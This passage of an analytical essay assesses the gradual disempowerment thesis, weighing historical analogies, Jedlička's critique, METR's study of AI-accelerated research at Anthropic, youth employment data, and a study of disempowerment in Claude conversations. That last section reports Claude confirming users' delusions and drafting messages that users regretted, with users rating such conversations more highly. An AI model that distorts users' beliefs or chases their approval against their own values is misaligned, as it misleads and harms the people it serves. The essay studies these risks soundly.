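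Rising welfare is less damaging to Ellul than it looks, because he did not predict poverty. He complained that people no longer directed technology, and welfare gains don't show who or what sets the direction. In the earlier example, consumers became twice as rich while their share of the economy fell to 7 per cent.

Kulveit and colleagues argue instead that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. Someone using a calculator still had to know which sum to do and what the answer meant. Firms and states therefore needed people throughout the period in which welfare rose, so the record cannot show what would happen if they stopped needing them.

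The history of the horse gives this answer some support. Railways in nineteenth-century America still needed horses to carry goods to and from the station. The number of horses and mules rose to about 26 million around the time of the First World War, then fell to about 3 million by 1960 as lorries and tractors replaced them. Someone in 1900 could have correctly observed that a century of machinery had only increased the demand for horses, but would have been badly wrong to expect this to continue. The comparison is limited because horses, unlike people, could not vote, own shares or organise.

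If Kulveit and colleagues are right, their reply answers the objection to the warning about AI, but it also removes most of the historical support that the older thesis gave the warning. Herders, power grids and Pentagon contracts all belong to the period when institutions needed people. These cases can still support the third premise, because they show competition and dependence leading people to results nobody chose, but not the fourth, which is about what institutions do when they no longer need people.

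### Being needed and being served

Better evidence for the fourth premise would come from people whom institutions did not need. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income and so depend less on taxing their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. But even Norway needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, so no rentier state is a full test of the premise.

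Pensioners are a more encouraging case. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies typically spend around 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters have reason to support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The case suggests that deliberate control can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while they live among others whose labour is still in demand.

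Being needed does not always protect people either. American planters depended completely on enslaved workers but did not serve their interests, because they could keep the labour without offering anything for it by preventing the workers from leaving or refusing. Dependence can also give a state reason to control people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's 2022 study of public schooling to show that states need their citizens, but Paglayan argues in it that governments often expanded primary schools after internal conflicts to teach children obedience.

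The first premise therefore needs to specify that institutions serve people when they need something those people can withhold. With that change, it is well supported. The fourth premise is then plausible for governments that have only ever listened to people because they had to. It is much less certain in countries where elections and courts already work, and it is unclear how long these would keep working if the officials who ran them no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

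### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual disempowerment scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about how societies respond to technology. He calls the scenarios essentially determinist and complains that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. He also says that the people in them watch their own decline without meaningful opposition.

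Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people will respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If enough depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers may blame AI for dismissals caused by bad management, and organise against it. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing movements of people who have lost their jobs or autonomy. This conflict could begin before the technology people fear exists. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. The 2026 proposals to pace AI are an early and fairly mild sign of people acting on what they expect.

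He also doubts that countries will all follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers and may absorb the shock better. The Chinese Communist Party can control both the companies and what the public hears about them. The American government has relied more on voluntary measures.

The charge of determinism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues explain why particular firms and governments would choose to replace people, and they propose ways to change those choices, such as requiring human oversight and taxing revenue from AI. They also describe regulation, elections and the threat of revolt as restraints that work today, and argue that AI will weaken them. Jedlička is right that they say little about how people would fight back in the meantime. In the earlier calculation, organised resistance might reduce *g* from 1.1 to 0.8, which would turn a total loss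 into a limited one.

Their best reply is that resistance usually works by withholding something. Jedlička mentions the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. After 148 days they won limits on how studios could use it, because the studios could not make their programmes without scripts. If AI could have written scripts that audiences liked just as well, the studios could have waited. Governments also depend on people who can refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Automated forces would not refuse such an order unless somebody had designed them to. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grew.

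One of Jedlička's examples fits this reply rather well. In the Swing Riots of the 1830s, English farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. The government hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. If they are right, Jedlička understates the labourers' success when he remarks that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Farmers had some reason to give way, because they lived among the labourers, needed them at harvest, and paid for poor relief when the labourers had no work.

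The reply is strong for the late stages of the process, when AI has already replaced most people, but much weaker for the early ones. Until then, workers, soldiers and taxpayers can still withhold their labour, service and taxes, and Jedlička argues that they may act on what they expect before it happens. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the early stages may look good. If incomes rise and public services improve, most people will have little to protest about, and an interest group may form too late, as in Winner's account of drift.

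But Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed. He accepts that rulers may suppress an uprising and come out stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. He gives good reasons to expect more turbulence than the gradual scenario describes, but his case for a different outcome is weaker.

Differences between countries might not help as much as he hopes either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones where people have the least influence. How serious this is depends on how much a weaker economy would harm a country. A country with nuclear weapons or reliable allies could fall some way behind without losing its independence, which Japan could not count on in 1853.

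### How fast institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society but expect the speed to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They class people who take only the potential seriously as technological determinists, because these people expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. This group includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology itself. Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

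If they are right, the second and third premises will take effect slowly, since a firm cannot replace people faster than it can reorganise around AI. That would give voters and unions more time to respond. But the slower pace would not change the direction, and the word "gradual" already allows for it.

An example from Kapoor and colleagues shows how complicated the reforms may be. Clinical trials slow down the development of medicines, and they ask what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation. Replacing some trials could save many lives. But a company running a trial has to persuade volunteers that it is safe and worthwhile, and needing their consent slows the process while giving them some influence over it. Simulations need no volunteers, so reformers who want to keep that influence would have to provide for it in some other way, for instance by giving patients seats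 on the body that approves the simulations.

### AI research at Anthropic

Evidence on the second premise comes from an unusually close study of one company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how much AI is speeding up AI development. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

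*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of this acceleration to help from AI. On those figures, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the restriction to well-defined tasks. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this restriction matters because they see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers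 rejected the papers AI agents produced.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of their product:

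output = √(labour × computing).

With the same amount of computing, doubling the output requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra therefore estimates the increase in labour at four to nine times, and perhaps ten times today because good ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelve times.

These large numbers make it much easier to believe that AI can do skilled intellectual work, but they are weaker evidence that it replaces the people who do that work. Cotra compares the effect to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which would make each researcher more valuable to the company. That would happen in the early phase of the wage model, when pay is still rising, but it would also happen if AI went on assisting researchers indefinitely. A company that kept up the same pace with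 far fewer researchers would be better evidence of replacement.

The report also bears on the third premise, perhaps unintentionally. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but it means competition has limited what the public can learn about one of the changes it would need to understand to respond.

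### Employment

If AI were already replacing people across the economy, the effect should appear in employment data. Studies published in 2026 found mixed evidence. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-old Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in the total number of employees.

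Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, probably caused part of the decline.

These comparisons support a narrow form of the second premise, in which AI reduces the demand for beginners in some occupations. They do not show that employers need people less overall. Labour's share of national income would be a better measure of that, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking it alongside AI's share. A fall in hiring could still matter more than its size suggests if it cuts off training. A law firm that stops hiring juniors in 2026 will have fewer experienced lawyers in 2036, and so more reason to rely on AI.

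### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a loss of influence on a much smaller scale, in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest would be disempowered to some extent if she responded to a public consultation with an AI-written comment that didn't express her view. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a driver who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in this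 sense.

To protect privacy, one Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusions of persecution. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, the most common subject.

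Actual harm was harder to detect. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have taken an action that was not really their own, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, since many people who regret a message will not tell the chatbot. But the ratings are fairly rough. More than 95 per cent were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe cases.

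The study bears mainly on the second premise, in the domain of culture, because it shows some people letting AI make judgments and write personal messages that they would once have handled themselves. It provides little evidence about the fourth. A man who lets Claude write his love letters has given up some control over his own life, but no institution has stopped needing him. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a link through work. If teams of people and AI produce more than people alone, but their output reflects the people's values less well, competition could spread those teams and the distortion with them.

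Its finding on users' ratings is more relevant to the third premise. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they approved of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of people who left feedback may have changed. A company that trained its models to win immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. But users may also have good reasons to defer to advice, as patients do with a competent doctor. Asking the same users a month later whether they were glad they had followed the advice would help to distinguish justified deference from disempowerment.
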